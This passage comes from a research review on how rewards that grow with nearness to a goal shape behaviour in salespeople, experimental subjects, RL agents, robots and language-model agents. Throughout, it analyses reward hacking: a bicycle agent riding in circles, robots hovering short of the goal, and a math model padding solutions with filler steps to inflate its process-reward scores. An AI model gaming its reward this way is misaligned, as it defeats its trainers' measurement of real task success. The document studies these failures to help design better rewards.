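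The agencies and the software salespeople had both a target and a deadline, so these cases can't show the effect of either alone. Comparing people who face the same deadline at different distances from the target partly separates the two effects. *Bonuses Versus Commissions* (Kishore, Rao and colleagues, 2013) made this comparison at a pharmaceutical company. Toward the end of a quarter, salespeople close to their quota brought sales forward, while those unlikely to reach it pushed sales into the next quarter. Both groups had the same deadline, so their distance from the quota must have influenced what they did.

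### Pay that jumps and pay that rises gradually

A large payment for reaching a target can make the last small step extremely valuable. A proximity-scaled reward rises gradually, so evidence from lump-sum payments may have little bearing on it. The pharmaceutical company allows a comparison because it switched from a lump-sum plan to a gradual one. Kishore and colleagues analyzed 14,000 monthly observations from 458 sales territories over three years, with the switch halfway through.

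Under the old plan, a salesperson who reached the quota received a lump sum of about 2.5% of it. The new plan paid a commission of 8.33% on all sales above 70% of that quota. Both plans therefore paid the same amount to someone who just met the old quota. The table shows the pay for a quota of 100.

| Sales in the quarter | 70 | 90 | 99 | 100 | 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lump-sum bonus | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
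| Commission | 0 | 1.67 | 2.42 | 2.50 | 3.33 |

The sale that takes the total from 99 to 100 is worth 2.5 under the bonus and 0.083 under the commission, a thirtyfold difference. Salespeople played timing games under both plans, but more under the bonus. Productivity was about 24% higher under the commission, especially among less able salespeople, many of whom would have had little chance of earning the bonus.

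But the gradual plan had a drawback. Salespeople were supposed to visit doctors to explain the company's drugs and pharmacies to sell them. Visits to pharmacies led to immediate sales. Visits to doctors were valuable to the company but did little for the figures that determined pay. Once salespeople on the bonus had met their quota, they had nothing more to gain from extra sales that quarter and spent more time on doctors. Those on commission kept concentrating on sales, because each one still earned them money. The gradual plan therefore reduced one distortion but worsened another, the neglect of work that the plan didn't measure.

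The whole sales force changed plans at the same time, so there was no comparison group, and some of the 24% may reflect other changes at the company or in its market. This matters less for the finding about timing games, since a growing market wouldn't by itself explain why the pattern around the quota weakened.

People can also respond to a threshold at which their total pay doesn't jump. Kuhn and Yu (2021), in *Kinks as Goals*, studied small retail sales teams that had both a lump-sum bonus and several points at which the commission rate increased. The teams' sales bunched at the bonus, as expected, but also at the points where the rate increased. A team that cared only about money should rarely stop at those points, because if one more sale was worth the effort at the lower rate, the next should be even more worthwhile at the higher one. *Kinks as Goals* explains that bunching at a bonus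 can't show whether people want the money or the satisfaction of reaching a goal, because either motive would produce it. Bunching where only the rate changes is better evidence that people treat the threshold itself as a goal, as the unpaid students did with nine words.

The $2 for nine words and an award for meeting a job-placement standard both come all at once when the target is met. The software vendor's accelerating commission is closer to a gradual rise, although its rate may go up in steps. The commission plans here are more like progress rewards than true proximity-scaled rewards, because they pay only for further sales. Acceleration makes them somewhat similar to proximity-scaled rewards, since the same sale earns more when the total is already high. But no employer here paid staff for staying just short of quota, so they had no reason to stay there.

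### The last opportunity to cheat

An ending can affect honesty even when there is no target. In *Cheating at the end to avoid regret*, Effron, Bryan and Murnighan (2015) combined the results of their four experiments in a meta-analysis covering over 25,000 opportunities to cheat and more than 2,500 people. The odds of cheating were almost three times as high at the end of a series as earlier. If 10% of people would cheat at an earlier opportunity, for example, tripling the odds would raise the figure to 25%, not 30%.

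In the coin-flipping experiments, people flipped coins privately at home and received a small cash prize for each win they reported. Nobody could catch an individual liar, but honest reports should average about 50% wins. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat at the End* describes a version in which some people expected seven flips and others expected ten. Those who expected seven were fairly honest until the seventh flip, when about two-thirds reported a win. If half of them really lost, about a third of the losers must have lied. Those who expected ten stayed fairly honest through the seventh flip and began to cheat on the tenth.

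Everyone had the same number of earlier opportunities to cheat by the seventh flip, so the difference between the groups must have come from their expectations about the future. Running out of self-control, growing used to cheating or feeling owed a reward for earlier honesty should have affected both groups equally. Kellogg Insight's *Employees Are More Likely to Cheat on Their Way out the Door* (2016) describes a further test, which added a surprise eighth flip for people who had expected seven. Cheating rose on the seventh flip and fell on the eighth.

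Effron and colleagues attribute the effect to anticipated regret, meaning that people expect to be sorry later if they pass up their last chance of easy money. Their analyses of what participants said about regret support this. Some people may instead allow themselves one lie and save it in case they get lucky and don't need it. They would lie on the seventh flip and then be honest on the eighth. Either way, people weren't getting closer to a larger reward, because every flip paid the same.

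The effect also appeared in paid work. Temporary workers were paid by the minute to review short essays and reported how long each one took, unaware that the researchers were timing them. They overstated their time most on the essay they believed was their last, by at least 25%, according to Scientific American. However, the researchers' data suggest that the effect may be limited to series of fewer than about 20 opportunities to cheat.

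### Lower standards in the middle

Touré-Tillery and Fishbach (2012), in *The End Justifies the Means, but Only in the Middle*, found nearly the opposite pattern. In one of their experiments, described in Chicago Booth Review (2014), participants proofread ten passages and privately flipped a coin before each to decide whether to read a short or a long version. Both versions earned the same number of points. Close to half of participants reported reading the short version of the first, second and tenth passages, as chance would predict. For the sixth and seventh, the share was about 70%, which implies that roughly 40% of those who should have read the long version switched to the short one.

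In another experiment, participants colored seven pictures and got a stamp for each on a card with seven boxes. The experimenter once pretended to forget having stamped the card and offered a second stamp. People were less likely to accept it after the second or sixth picture than after the fourth, even though an extra stamp after the sixth would have filled the card with one picture still to color. This seems to conflict with the word game, in which students lied most when they were one word short. But those students ticked a box after the experimenters had left the room, whereas accepting a stamp meant deceiving someone face to face.

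The pattern also held for the quality of work. Participants who cut out five shapes cut the first and last more precisely than the three in between. The proofreading experiments on effort described earlier found a similar low point in the middle for some groups. Touré-Tillery and Fishbach think people believe that the first and last tasks in a series say more about them. When the experimenters praised a participant's work on only one shape, the participant's opinion of their own skill rose more if that shape was first or last than if it was in the middle.

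The proofreaders were honest on the last passage, while the coin flippers cheated on the last flip. Both groups flipped in private and had ten or fewer opportunities to cheat, so anonymity can't easily explain the difference, and the length of the series can't explain it. Self-image is a more plausible explanation, because proofreading reflects on a person's ability and diligence far more than calling a coin does. But the essay reviewers were also doing real work, and they still overbilled at the end.

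The remaining possible explanation is the kind of gain that dishonesty offered. The coin flippers and essay reviewers could take extra cash, and passing up a last chance at cash may feel like a waste. The proofreaders could only shorten their work, which may be most tempting in the middle, when people are tired and still have several passages to go, and least tempting when they're about to finish. No experiment here tests this explanation directly. To test it, researchers could give everyone the same private coin flips and the same known ending, and randomly offer some people cash and others a shorter task.

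For small amounts of money and a short series, the evidence for cheating at the end is stronger, because Effron and colleagues studied many more opportunities to cheat and varied when people expected the series to end. The shape-cutting experiment suggests that standards for the quality of work can improve at the end, but it tested only five shapes and had no deadline that would have forced participants to rush.

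### Defection in games with a known last round

In the coin-flipping experiments, cheating earned as much on the first flip as on the last. In a repeated *prisoner's dilemma*, however, a person's earnings depend on when they stop cooperating. In each round, two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. For example, they might get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting always earns more in a single round, but the other player may respond by no longer cooperating in later rounds.

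If the game lasts ten rounds, a player whose partner cooperates until betrayed and then always defects earns 30 points by cooperating throughout. Defecting only in the tenth round earns 27 + 5 = 32, because the partner has no chance to respond. Defecting from the ninth round on earns 24 + 5 + 1 = 30, so waiting until the last round is best. But if the partner also plans to defect in the tenth round, waiting until then earns only 27 + 1 = 28, and defecting in the ninth is better. A partner who expects this should defect in the eighth. The same reasoning carries back to the first round, so two perfectly rational players who knew each other to be rational would never cooperate.

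People don't behave this way at first. Selten and Stoecker (1986), in *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, had participants play 25 ten-round games with changing partners. Most learned to cooperate for much of the game and defect near the end, and they began to defect earlier as they gained experience. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, combined earlier experiments with a new one and found the same shift toward earlier defection in every version of the game they tested. The shift was sometimes so slow that players still cooperated in many rounds by the end of the experiment. How much they cooperated at the start depended on the payoffs and the length of the game, though neither should matter according to the argument from the last round.

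The payoffs are identical in every round, so no reward grows as the end approaches. Players defect late because their partners will soon have no opportunity to punish them. This is end-of-episode exploitation in the strict sense, since a defector would lose later cooperation if the game continued. Lying about the last coin flip also shifts when the experimenter changes the expected ending, but it isn't exploitation in this sense because the liar would have kept the money even if the flips had continued.

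## Experiments with simulated agents and robots

The rats, customers and salespeople in the earlier experiments earned nothing for staying near a goal. Simulated agents and robots are often rewarded for it, so experiments on them give more direct evidence about proximity-scaled rewards. The main weakness of these experiments is that most compare success rates, and few record what the agent was doing when it failed.

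### Circling and vibrating in the 1990s

The best-known early case is *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle while steering it toward a goal. Borrowing an idea from behavioral psychology, they rewarded the agent for moving toward the goal. Forbes and colleagues recount that the agent could earn unlimited reward by riding in circles without ever reaching the goal.

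Suppose the goal is far away and the bicycle rides in a circle 10 meters across. On each lap it gets 10 meters closer to the goal and then 10 meters farther away. If the agent earns 1 for each meter of approach and loses nothing for retreat, it earns 10 per lap. With a progress reward, which also subtracts 1 for each meter of retreat, it would earn 0. Randløv and Alstrøm eventually trained an agent that could both balance and reach the goal.

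Forbes and colleagues also mention a soccer robot from the 1999 paper that proved the invariance theorem. Its designers rewarded it for touching the ball, and it learned to stand beside the ball and vibrate so that it touched it repeatedly. This reward was for contact rather than approach, but the fault was the same, because losing contact carried no penalty and regaining it earned a reward. In both cases the agent had found a behavior that earned more reward than the intended one, so longer training would not have helped. Both cases are anecdotes, though, and don't show how often such rewards go wrong.

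### Traps on the way to the goal

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers also studied traps like the circular track described earlier, where an agent stalls even though lingering earns nothing. Trott and colleagues tested a maze in which the agent, a moving point, had 50 steps to reach a goal. In most of their experiments, the reward depended only on where the agent ended the episode. It was 1 if the agent was within a set distance of the goal, and otherwise the negative of the remaining distance. Agents trained on this reward with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, headed for a corridor at the top of the maze and did not reach the goal in any of five training runs.

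Their remedy, called Sibling Rivalry, makes two attempts from the same start toward the same goal and uses the end point of each to correct the reward of the other. A failed attempt receives

−(distance to the goal) + (distance to the other attempt's end point),

with a maximum of 0. Suppose the first attempt ends in a trap 2 meters from the goal. If the second ends in the same place, it gets −2 + 0 = −2. If it instead wanders to a point 4 meters from the goal and 3 meters from the first attempt, it gets −4 + 3 = −1. Under the plain distance reward, wandering would have earned −4, which is worse than joining the first attempt in the trap. The correction makes it better to end up somewhere else.

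The method also usually ignores the closer of the two attempts unless it reached the goal, so that the agent doesn't learn to repeat a failed attempt just because it ended closer. As the agent starts to succeed regularly, the correction fades and only the reward for success remains.

With this change, the agent found the goal in all five runs. Two methods that explore without a distance reward each found it in one run out of five, and a third never found it. Distance was therefore useful once the agent had a reason not to settle at the nearest point it could easily reach. The change requires researchers to restart the agent from chosen positions, which is much easier in a simulator than with a physical robot.

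Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, found that a distance reward could even harm an agent that was learning well without one. They trained a simulated robot arm first from positions where the task was almost complete, then from positions farther and farther from the goal, concentrating on those where it succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time. The only reward was 1 for finishing the task, which also ended the episode.

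They added a penalty for distance on two tasks. In one, the arm had to slide a ring down a 15-centimeter peg, and the penalty made little difference. In the other, it had to insert a key, turn it 90 degrees clockwise, push it forward and turn it back. Here the penalty made performance considerably worse.

The key was probably harder because the robot must first turn it away from its final orientation, so the correct movement increases the distance to the goal. The ring presents a similar problem, because the robot has to lift it over the top of the peg. Florensa and colleagues note that a robot rewarded only for how close the ring is to the bottom of the peg learns to put the ring down beside the peg. Practicing first with the ring already on the peg may have prevented this mistake.

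Waiting was never the best choice in the key task, because the robot incurred a penalty at every step until it finished, for up to 500 steps. The robot failed because small improvements in the reward led it in the wrong direction. A larger final reward would not have helped much if the robot seldom reached it.

### Early rewards for a courier

In *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map*, Mirowski, Grimes and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to find its way around London, Paris and New York using photographs from Google Street View. Whenever the agent came within 100 meters of its destination, it received a reward and a new destination. This continued for 1,000 steps.

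The agent also received early rewards once it was within 200 meters of the destination. At a distance of *d* meters, the early reward was (200 − *d*)/100 times the arrival reward. The photographs are about 10 meters apart, so an agent walking straight in would collect 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 0.9 = 4.5 times the arrival reward on the way. Without restrictions on these rewards, an agent could stand 110 meters from the destination and collect 0.9 times the arrival reward at every step.

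Mirowski and colleagues gave the early reward only once at each location, and only if the agent was getting closer to the destination. Without the one-time limit, the agent could repeatedly step back to 120 meters and forward to 110, much as the bicycle rode in circles. If it didn't have to be getting closer, it could collect rewards by touring every street between 100 and 200 meters from the destination. With both restrictions, it can still gain some extra reward by approaching along several streets, but it eventually runs out of new locations.

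The researchers describe this as a precaution against "harvesting" and don't report any agent doing it. Their task also gave the agent less reason to linger than most tasks do, because a courier that arrives gets a new destination and can start earning again. In the corridor example, reaching the goal ended all future reward.

The researchers also worried that early rewards could keep the agent from learning to read the description of its destination. The agent received its latest reward as an input, so it could find the destination by moving wherever the reward rose. It would then be unable to find destinations without the early rewards. Starting the rewards farther out made learning much easier, but the researchers kept them within 200 meters of the destination. They began with destinations up to 500 meters away and gradually increased the distance to as much as 5 kilometers.

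One test by Mirowski and colleagues shows how an agent can come near a goal and fail to reach it for reasons unrelated to its reward. They excluded a quarter of the possible destinations from training and then sent the agent to them. It missed 11% of these destinations when the excluded areas were squares about 250 meters wide, and 38% when they were about a kilometer wide. It took about as many steps to cover the first half of the distance in both cases (229 and 243). The researchers think the agent had learned roughly where to go but not how to make the final approach, a failure that an observer could easily mistake for hovering.

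### Turning on the spot until time runs out

More recent robots have the same problems. Kuhlmann, Wolfram and colleagues (2025), in *Sight Over Site*, trained a simulated robot to find a place from which it could see a target. The robot had 100 steps and received several rewards:

- up to 0.2 per step for facing the target, and down to −1 for facing away
- 2.5 for each meter of progress toward the best viewpoint, and −2.5 for each meter of retreat
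- −0.05 for every step
- 10 for success, and −10 for colliding with something or running out of time

During training, the robot often turned back and forth on the spot until the episode timed out. Kuhlmann and colleagues attribute this to the reward for facing the target. They added a penalty of 0.5 per step when the robot stayed within about 9 centimeters of its recent positions for more than three steps.

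The table estimates the total reward for three behaviors when the viewpoint is about 2 meters away, the average distance in their scenes. It leaves out discounting and assumes that the other rewards stayed the same.

| Behavior | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Face the target until time runs out | 5 | −43 |
| Go straight to the viewpoint | 15 | 15 |
| Collide soon after setting off | −10 | −10 |

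A robot that stood still could collect a reward of about 15 while it waited, which outweighed the penalty for running out of time. But going to the viewpoint earned three times as much in total, so a robot that could get there reliably did better by going.

In tests that didn't allow collisions, a robot moving at random succeeded only 5.5% of the time. If a robot collides whenever it fails, setting off is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 60%, so standing still was the better choice early in training. But a robot that never sets off doesn't get better at avoiding obstacles. With the penalty, setting off is better than standing still even if the robot collides.

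This case falls between the bicycle and key examples. The reward for facing the target made waiting worthwhile, but only for a robot that had not yet learned the task. An observer who compared the total reward for waiting with the total for finishing, as suggested earlier, would correctly call this a failure to learn, but would miss that the reward helped cause it.

Unlike the bicycle's reward, this one also has a penalty for facing away from the target that is up to five times as large as the reward for facing it. A robot moving in a circle therefore loses about 0.25 per step on average, so it can't gain reward by circling as the bicycle did.

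The finished robot succeeded in 81% of test episodes without collisions, compared with 20% for an earlier navigation system trained to reach the target itself. Kuhlmann and colleagues don't give a success rate for a robot trained without the penalty for standing still, so it isn't clear how much of this improvement came from the penalty.

### Rising reward and falling success

In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared rewards for progress and nearness on the same tasks. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to divide a robot's task into stages and write a program that scores overall progress on the task, Φ, from the positions of the robot and the objects. At each step, the robot received a potential-based reward computed from Φ, along with a bonus for success. GPT-4o wrote the program before training began, so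 no language model had to monitor the robot.

For comparison, the researchers trained other robots with Φ itself as the reward. These robots' success rate rose and then fell, while their total reward per episode kept rising.

These robots learned to succeed in some episodes, but with more training they found ways to earn more reward and succeeded less often, as the corridor example predicts. This is better evidence of a faulty reward than a robot stalling would be. When a robot stalls because it can't learn the last movement, it never succeeds and its reward levels off.

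This could have happened in at least two ways. If success ended the episode, finishing would have cut off the rewards for being nearly finished. If the episode continued after success, GPT-4o's program must have scored some unfinished states at least as high as the finished task. Zhang, Gao and colleagues observe that a robot could fail while receiving a high reward, but they don't describe what the robots did instead or make clear whether these robots still received the success bonus. If they didn't, the missing bonus may have contributed to the decline.

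The strength of the incentive would also have depended on the discount factor, which was 0.99 for one of their training algorithms and 0.8 for the other. By the condition for delay given earlier, a robot earning 0.9 per step just short of the goal would need a final bonus 20 times as large at 0.99 as at 0.8.

The robots trained on changes in Φ did much better. On two difficult tasks, taking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, they succeeded almost every time, while the other methods in the study succeeded less than 15% of the time. Part of this success came from telling the robots which step they were on. Robots without this information learned more slowly but still did better than robots trained on a reward function that a language model had written for the whole task at once.

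The *Robo-Dopamine* experiments described earlier, done with real robots, also favored potential-based shaping. Tan and colleagues judged success in those experiments' training by estimated progress, but Zhang, Gao and colleagues used the simulator's own success condition, which made the latter group's robots less likely to earn the bonus for an almost finished task.

### A bonus that switches on near completion

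Other designers still reward nearness deliberately. Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, argue that progress rewards can become weak near the goal and make a robot's final movements sluggish. They use CLIP, a model that measures how well images and text match, to compare the robot's camera image with a description of the finished task, such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open." The resulting score, Φ, determines a basic reward and a bonus:

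bonus = β × (1 + ΔΦ) / (1 + e^(−k(Φ − τ))).

τ is the score at which the bonus reaches half its full size, k controls how sharply it switches on, and β sets its size. ΔΦ is the increase in Φ since the last step, or zero if Φ fell. The table shows the bonus for a robot that holds still, using the suggested values τ = 0.7, k = 10 and β = 0.5.

| Score Φ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
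| Bonus per step | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.48 |

The bonus depends far more on position than on progress. A robot that stays at 0.9 earns 0.44 at every step. Moving from 0.8 to 0.9 earns 0.48, but going back and forth between the two averages only about 0.42 per step. The bonus therefore doesn't encourage the robot to go back and forth, though it may encourage it to stay where it is.

Whether the robot should stop short of the goal depends on what happens after success. If success ends the episode and γ is 0.99, staying at 0.9 is worth about 44 in bonuses, so the robot should finish only if the reward for finishing is larger. If the episode continues, the robot can stay at the goal and earn 0.48 per step, which makes finishing the best choice. But stopping at 0.9 loses only about 8% of the bonus, so the robot has little incentive to learn a difficult last movement.

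Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues don't say whether success ended their training episodes. They report how often the robot succeeded at any point in an episode and how often it was still successful at the end. These measures can differ only if episodes continue after success, so their test episodes probably continued.

In practice, the bonus may have been too small to matter. They calculate the score as

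Φ = 0.7 × (similarity to the description) − 0.3 × (similarity to the first image).

Φ can't exceed 0.7 unless the current image has a negative similarity to the first one, so 0.9 is probably out of reach. Suppose the two similarities are 0.3 and 0.8, which are plausible values for CLIP. Then Φ is −0.03 and the bonus is about 0.0003. Unless the researchers rescaled the scores, the switch would have stayed off, and nearly all of the effect would have come from the basic reward. That reward could be either Φ itself or the change in Φ, and only the first would reward hovering. (They also treat 0.1 as the default value of β in a later experiment, which would make the bonus smaller still.)

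Adding this signal to a hand-written reward helped a simulated four-legged robot learn more quickly to walk to a target and succeed more often over 2 million training steps. The researchers present the results mainly as learning curves and don't report how long the robot spent near the target before reaching it. The experiment supports using the signal to speed up learning, but it doesn't show whether the signal causes hovering.

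They also checked the score on its own, using images from six successful episodes at 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% completion. The score rose in 13 of the 18 steps from one image to the next, and it rose at every step in only two of the six episodes. It works best when the scene changes visibly, as when a drawer opens. In the peg-insertion task, the peg was only about 7 pixels long in the image CLIP received, so the final movement could barely change the score. A robot guided by it might get little or no additional reward for pushing the peg in, even with a perfectly designed formula.

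### Rewards written by language models

Language models now write many reward functions, often ones that grow as the agent nears a goal. Lee and colleagues illustrate their method with a program for a humanoid that has to push a package to a target. At every step, one term gives the humanoid a reward of 1 minus its distance from the package. The program adds this term to similar ones for the later stages of the task.

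Adding the reward terms together reduces the incentive to hover near the package, because a humanoid that stays close while pushing it keeps the first reward and gains another. If the humanoid lost the reward for one stage by starting the next, it would have a reason to stay where it was.

A proximity-scaled reward can also encourage the humanoid to throw the package. In an invented example, an episode lasts 100 steps and continues after delivery, and the reward at each step is the package's closeness to the target, from 0 to 1. Pushing the package steadily for 80 steps earns about 40 on the way and 20 afterward, or 60 in total. Throwing it there in 20 steps earns about 10 on the way and 80 afterward, or 90 in total, because the package spends more time at the target. A reward given only for delivery would also favor speed if it were discounted, but not otherwise.

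The package-throwing humanoid mentioned at the start came from *Eureka*, an earlier system for writing rewards automatically. It trains agents on several candidate reward functions, selects the best and has a language model revise them using the success rate and the average value of each reward term. Lee and colleagues point out that very different failures can produce similar numbers. For example, the average for the final term could be low because the robot stopped near the target or because it never learned to approach it.

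Lee and colleagues therefore added feedback from video. A model that can interpret images reviews several attempts, scores each stage of the task from 0 to 1 and describes what went wrong. The system keeps the reward function with the highest average score and uses the descriptions to revise it. Robots trained this way followed their instructions more closely than those trained with *Eureka* but completed some tasks less often.

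This approach should make hovering and corner-cutting easier to detect, but that depends on what the model can see. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, judged how well the finished robots followed their instructions. When Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues tested a smaller model on still images, it sometimes described a peg lying on the table as "partially inserted." A model that makes this mistake could give a high score to a robot that never started the last step.

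## Experiments that train language-model agents on progress

Unfinished work is easier to score when a language model edits computer files than when a robot puts a peg in a hole. A program can compare the files with the correct ones at any moment, whereas a camera image may not show whether the peg is halfway in. The comparison requires knowing what the files should look like partway through the task. In *Tev*, researchers at Adobe and UCLA built 1,170 practice tasks that provide this information and compared several ways of rewarding progress on them.

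### Scoring unfinished work

Each task is built from its answer. For one task, a program generates a retail company's complete records, including its customers, products and transactions. It writes them to ordinary data files, then damages the files by applying a list of changes, such as duplicating some entries and deleting others. The agent gets only the damaged files and has to build a clean database from them. Because the program has the original records and the steps needed to restore them, it can compute what the database should contain after each step.

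The progress score Φ runs from 0 to 1. The program divides the work into parts, such as loading the transactions and calculating totals, and gives each part a weight. It then scores each part from 0 to 1 but caps the score at that of the weakest part it depends on:

Φ = sum over all parts of weight × (lowest score among the part and everything it depends on).

If a task has two equally weighted parts, transactions and totals, and the totals depend on the transactions, then Φ is 0.4 when the transactions are 40% right and the totals look perfect. A plain average would be 0.7. The cap keeps an agent from getting credit for a polished report based on bad data. Φ falls if the agent overwrites a correct table with a wrong one.

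The reward for an attempt is 0.25 × Φ for its final state, plus 1 if the agent submits work that passes a strict final check. During training, the agent receives 0.25 × the change in Φ for each turn, and the reward for the last turn also includes any reward for passing.

The researchers tested whether Φ would help when every attempt in a group fails and the model can learn nothing from the final check alone. A 27-billion-parameter model tried each of 12 versions of the retail task eight times before training and eight times after. None of the 192 attempts passed, but Φ varied within all 24 groups, so the model could have learned something from each group.

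An observer could easily mistake a failure to submit for hovering, as in one group of eight attempts by the trained model. Two attempts submitted an incomplete database, and five used up the context window, the most text the model can handle in one attempt. The eighth built the complete database but never submitted it. That attempt earned 0.25 and would have earned 1.25 by submitting, so the agent had a strong incentive to submit. Failing to submit was also common without any reward for progress, as the untrained model ran out of context before submitting in 52% of its attempts across the practice tasks.

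### Paying for nearness at every turn

The researchers then trained copies of a 9-billion-parameter model on the same 264 tasks but with different rewards. They tested each copy five times on each of 18 tasks written by experts in computing and mathematics.

| Reward in training | Mean score | Mean of the best score in five attempts | Share of tasks fully solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
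| Final check only | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Final check and change in Φ | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Final check and change in Φ, pooled | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Final check and Φ itself | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.06 |

(The pooled version compares each turn with the average for whole attempts. The main version compares it with the same turn in other attempts.)

The agent that earned Φ itself at every turn matched the best agent's mean score but fully solved fewer tasks. The researchers also report, without figures, that its attempts were longer and more often ran out of context before submission. This is the closest known test of hovering in language-model agents, because the agent was rewarded every turn for having nearly finished work and often failed to submit it.

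The difference in solved tasks is too small to support a strong conclusion. The rates of 0.06 and 0.11 mean one and two tasks solved out of 18. On single attempts, the pass rates were 0.06 and 0.07, or about five and six successes in 90. The training settings list only one random seed. The pooled version also solved just one task, even though it rewarded changes in Φ. The increase in unsubmitted attempts is more interesting, but it could have another cause.

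When the researchers switched the reward from the change in Φ to Φ itself, they also switched the discount factor γ from 1 to 0. At γ = 0, training credits each turn only with that turn's reward, but hovering in the corridor example was worthwhile because of all the rewards still to come. By the condition for delay, waiting at γ = 0 is worthwhile only if one turn's reward for nearness exceeds the reward for finishing. Φ never exceeds that reward, so an agent with finished work had no incentive to hold it back.

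A likelier explanation is that the earlier turns received no credit for a later submission. The agent could learn to raise Φ on the current turn, but not to save enough context to submit at the end. *Tev* blames both the repeated reward for high Φ and the missing credit, and the experiment can't separate them. Doing so would take all four combinations:

| Reward each turn | γ = 0 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
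| Φ itself | Tested, more attempts ran out of context | Not tested |
| Change in Φ | Not tested | Tested, most tasks solved |

In theory, an agent should hover if it earns Φ itself and γ = 1, the usual setting for language models. Suppose the agent completes the database on turn 20 of 64 and earns 0.25 on every later turn. Waiting until the last turn to submit would add about 11 to its reward, while passing adds 1. An agent that learned to wait but overestimated its remaining context would run out before submitting.

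### When the less successful agent earns more

Rewarding the change in Φ can also give more reward to the less successful of two agents. As explained earlier, this can happen in *Tev* when their pass rates differ by less than 0.2, because the total reward includes the potential of the final state.

In an invented example, agent A passes 15% of the time and leaves nothing useful when it fails. Agent B never passes but always ends at Φ = 0.9. A earns 0.15 × 1.25 = 0.19 on average, and B earns 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.23, so training would favor B. A limit of 0.2 rules out little for weak agents. Even the trained 27-billion-parameter model passed only 16% of its attempts on the 18 test tasks.

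The example is rather artificial, since an agent that passes more often will usually also get further when it fails. The 9-billion-parameter results show no sign of the problem, because the agent trained only on the final check didn't pass more often than the one also rewarded for the change in Φ. But with five or six successes in 90 attempts, the comparison could easily miss a real loss.

### Keeping the progress score honest

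When every attempt in a group fails, the model learns only from differences in Φ, so it would learn any trick that raised Φ. *Tev* admitted a task only if 14 cheating strategies scored exactly 0 on it. These included leaving the output empty, copying the input and hard-coding the answers to one version of the task. Φ also had to rise over the course of a correct solution and fall when correct work was lost.

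The researchers kept the code for Φ separate from the code for the final check and the reference solutions, so that one bug couldn't corrupt all of them. They also kept the grading code out of the agent's files. Two independently written solutions had to produce identical output, which helps catch ambiguous instructions. These precautions are sensible, but the 14 strategies include only those the designers thought of, and an agent in training makes many thousands of attempts.

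*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows that training can fail badly when a progress score has little to do with the task. Agents carried out household tasks in a text-based simulator and had to predict what they would see next. Wang rewarded them when their accuracy rose from one step to the next and penalized them when it fell. These rewards could add up to at most 0.1 per attempt, while completing the task earned 10. Even so, all 11 runs with this reward and the usual form of GRPO collapsed. On the household tasks, the agents ended up predicting perfectly but completing no tasks and using all 50 steps.

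The usual form of GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If every attempt fails and the prediction reward is λs, where s is the total change in accuracy, the result is approximately

(λs − λ × average of s) / (λ × standard deviation of s) = (s − average of s) / (standard deviation of s).

The weight λ cancels in the division, so a tiny reward has the same influence as a large one. Wang confirmed this by cutting λ from 0.1 to 0.01, which left success at about 1%. Removing only the division raised success to 51.6%, close to the 49.5% that agents reached without a prediction reward. A small weight on progress, as in *Tev*, may therefore offer less protection than it seems to, depending on how the training algorithm scales rewards.

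Wang's agents stayed in predictable situations until time ran out, even though staying earned them nothing once their predictions were perfect and accuracy couldn't rise any further. This looked like hovering, but the agents were stuck in a behavior that training had led them into, and stopping the prediction reward afterward didn't end it.

### Models that score each step

Few tasks come with a program that can identify every correct intermediate state. For mathematics, researchers often train a second model, called a *process reward model*, to score each step of a written solution. Adding up these scores creates the same problem as adding up rewards for nearness, because a longer solution can get a higher total.

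In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that initially solved 24.9% of a set of competition problems. Rewarding only correct answers raised this to 30.6%. When they added scores for individual steps to the reward, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training data.

The model had learned to pad its solutions. In one example, when asked to find the tenth term of a number sequence, it began with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which scored above 0.9. It then wrote steps containing a single word or an emoji, which still scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The total came to 146.42. A correct answer earned 5, so 34 filler steps at 0.15 each added more to the score than solving the problem.

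Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. One subtracts a threshold from each score and sets any positive result to zero, so good steps earn nothing and bad ones lose reward. The other gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. This is the reverse of a progress reward, but the later scores still cancel, so the total depends only on the first step and the final answer. Accuracy with both remedies was 31.4%, so they prevented the damage, but this was less than one percentage point higher than the model achieved without step scores.

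In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) replaced the sum of the step scores with the lowest one. In a hypothetical solution, the steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. Adding a filler step that scores 0.5 raises the sum from 2.0 to 2.5 but leaves the minimum at 0.3, so padding no longer increases the reward.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained on summed scores collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 its average on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. It had learned to write plans without carrying them out, because planning steps scored well and attempts at a solution risked low scores. Training on the minimum score instead brought the average to 49.3, about the same as rewarding only correct answers (48.3).

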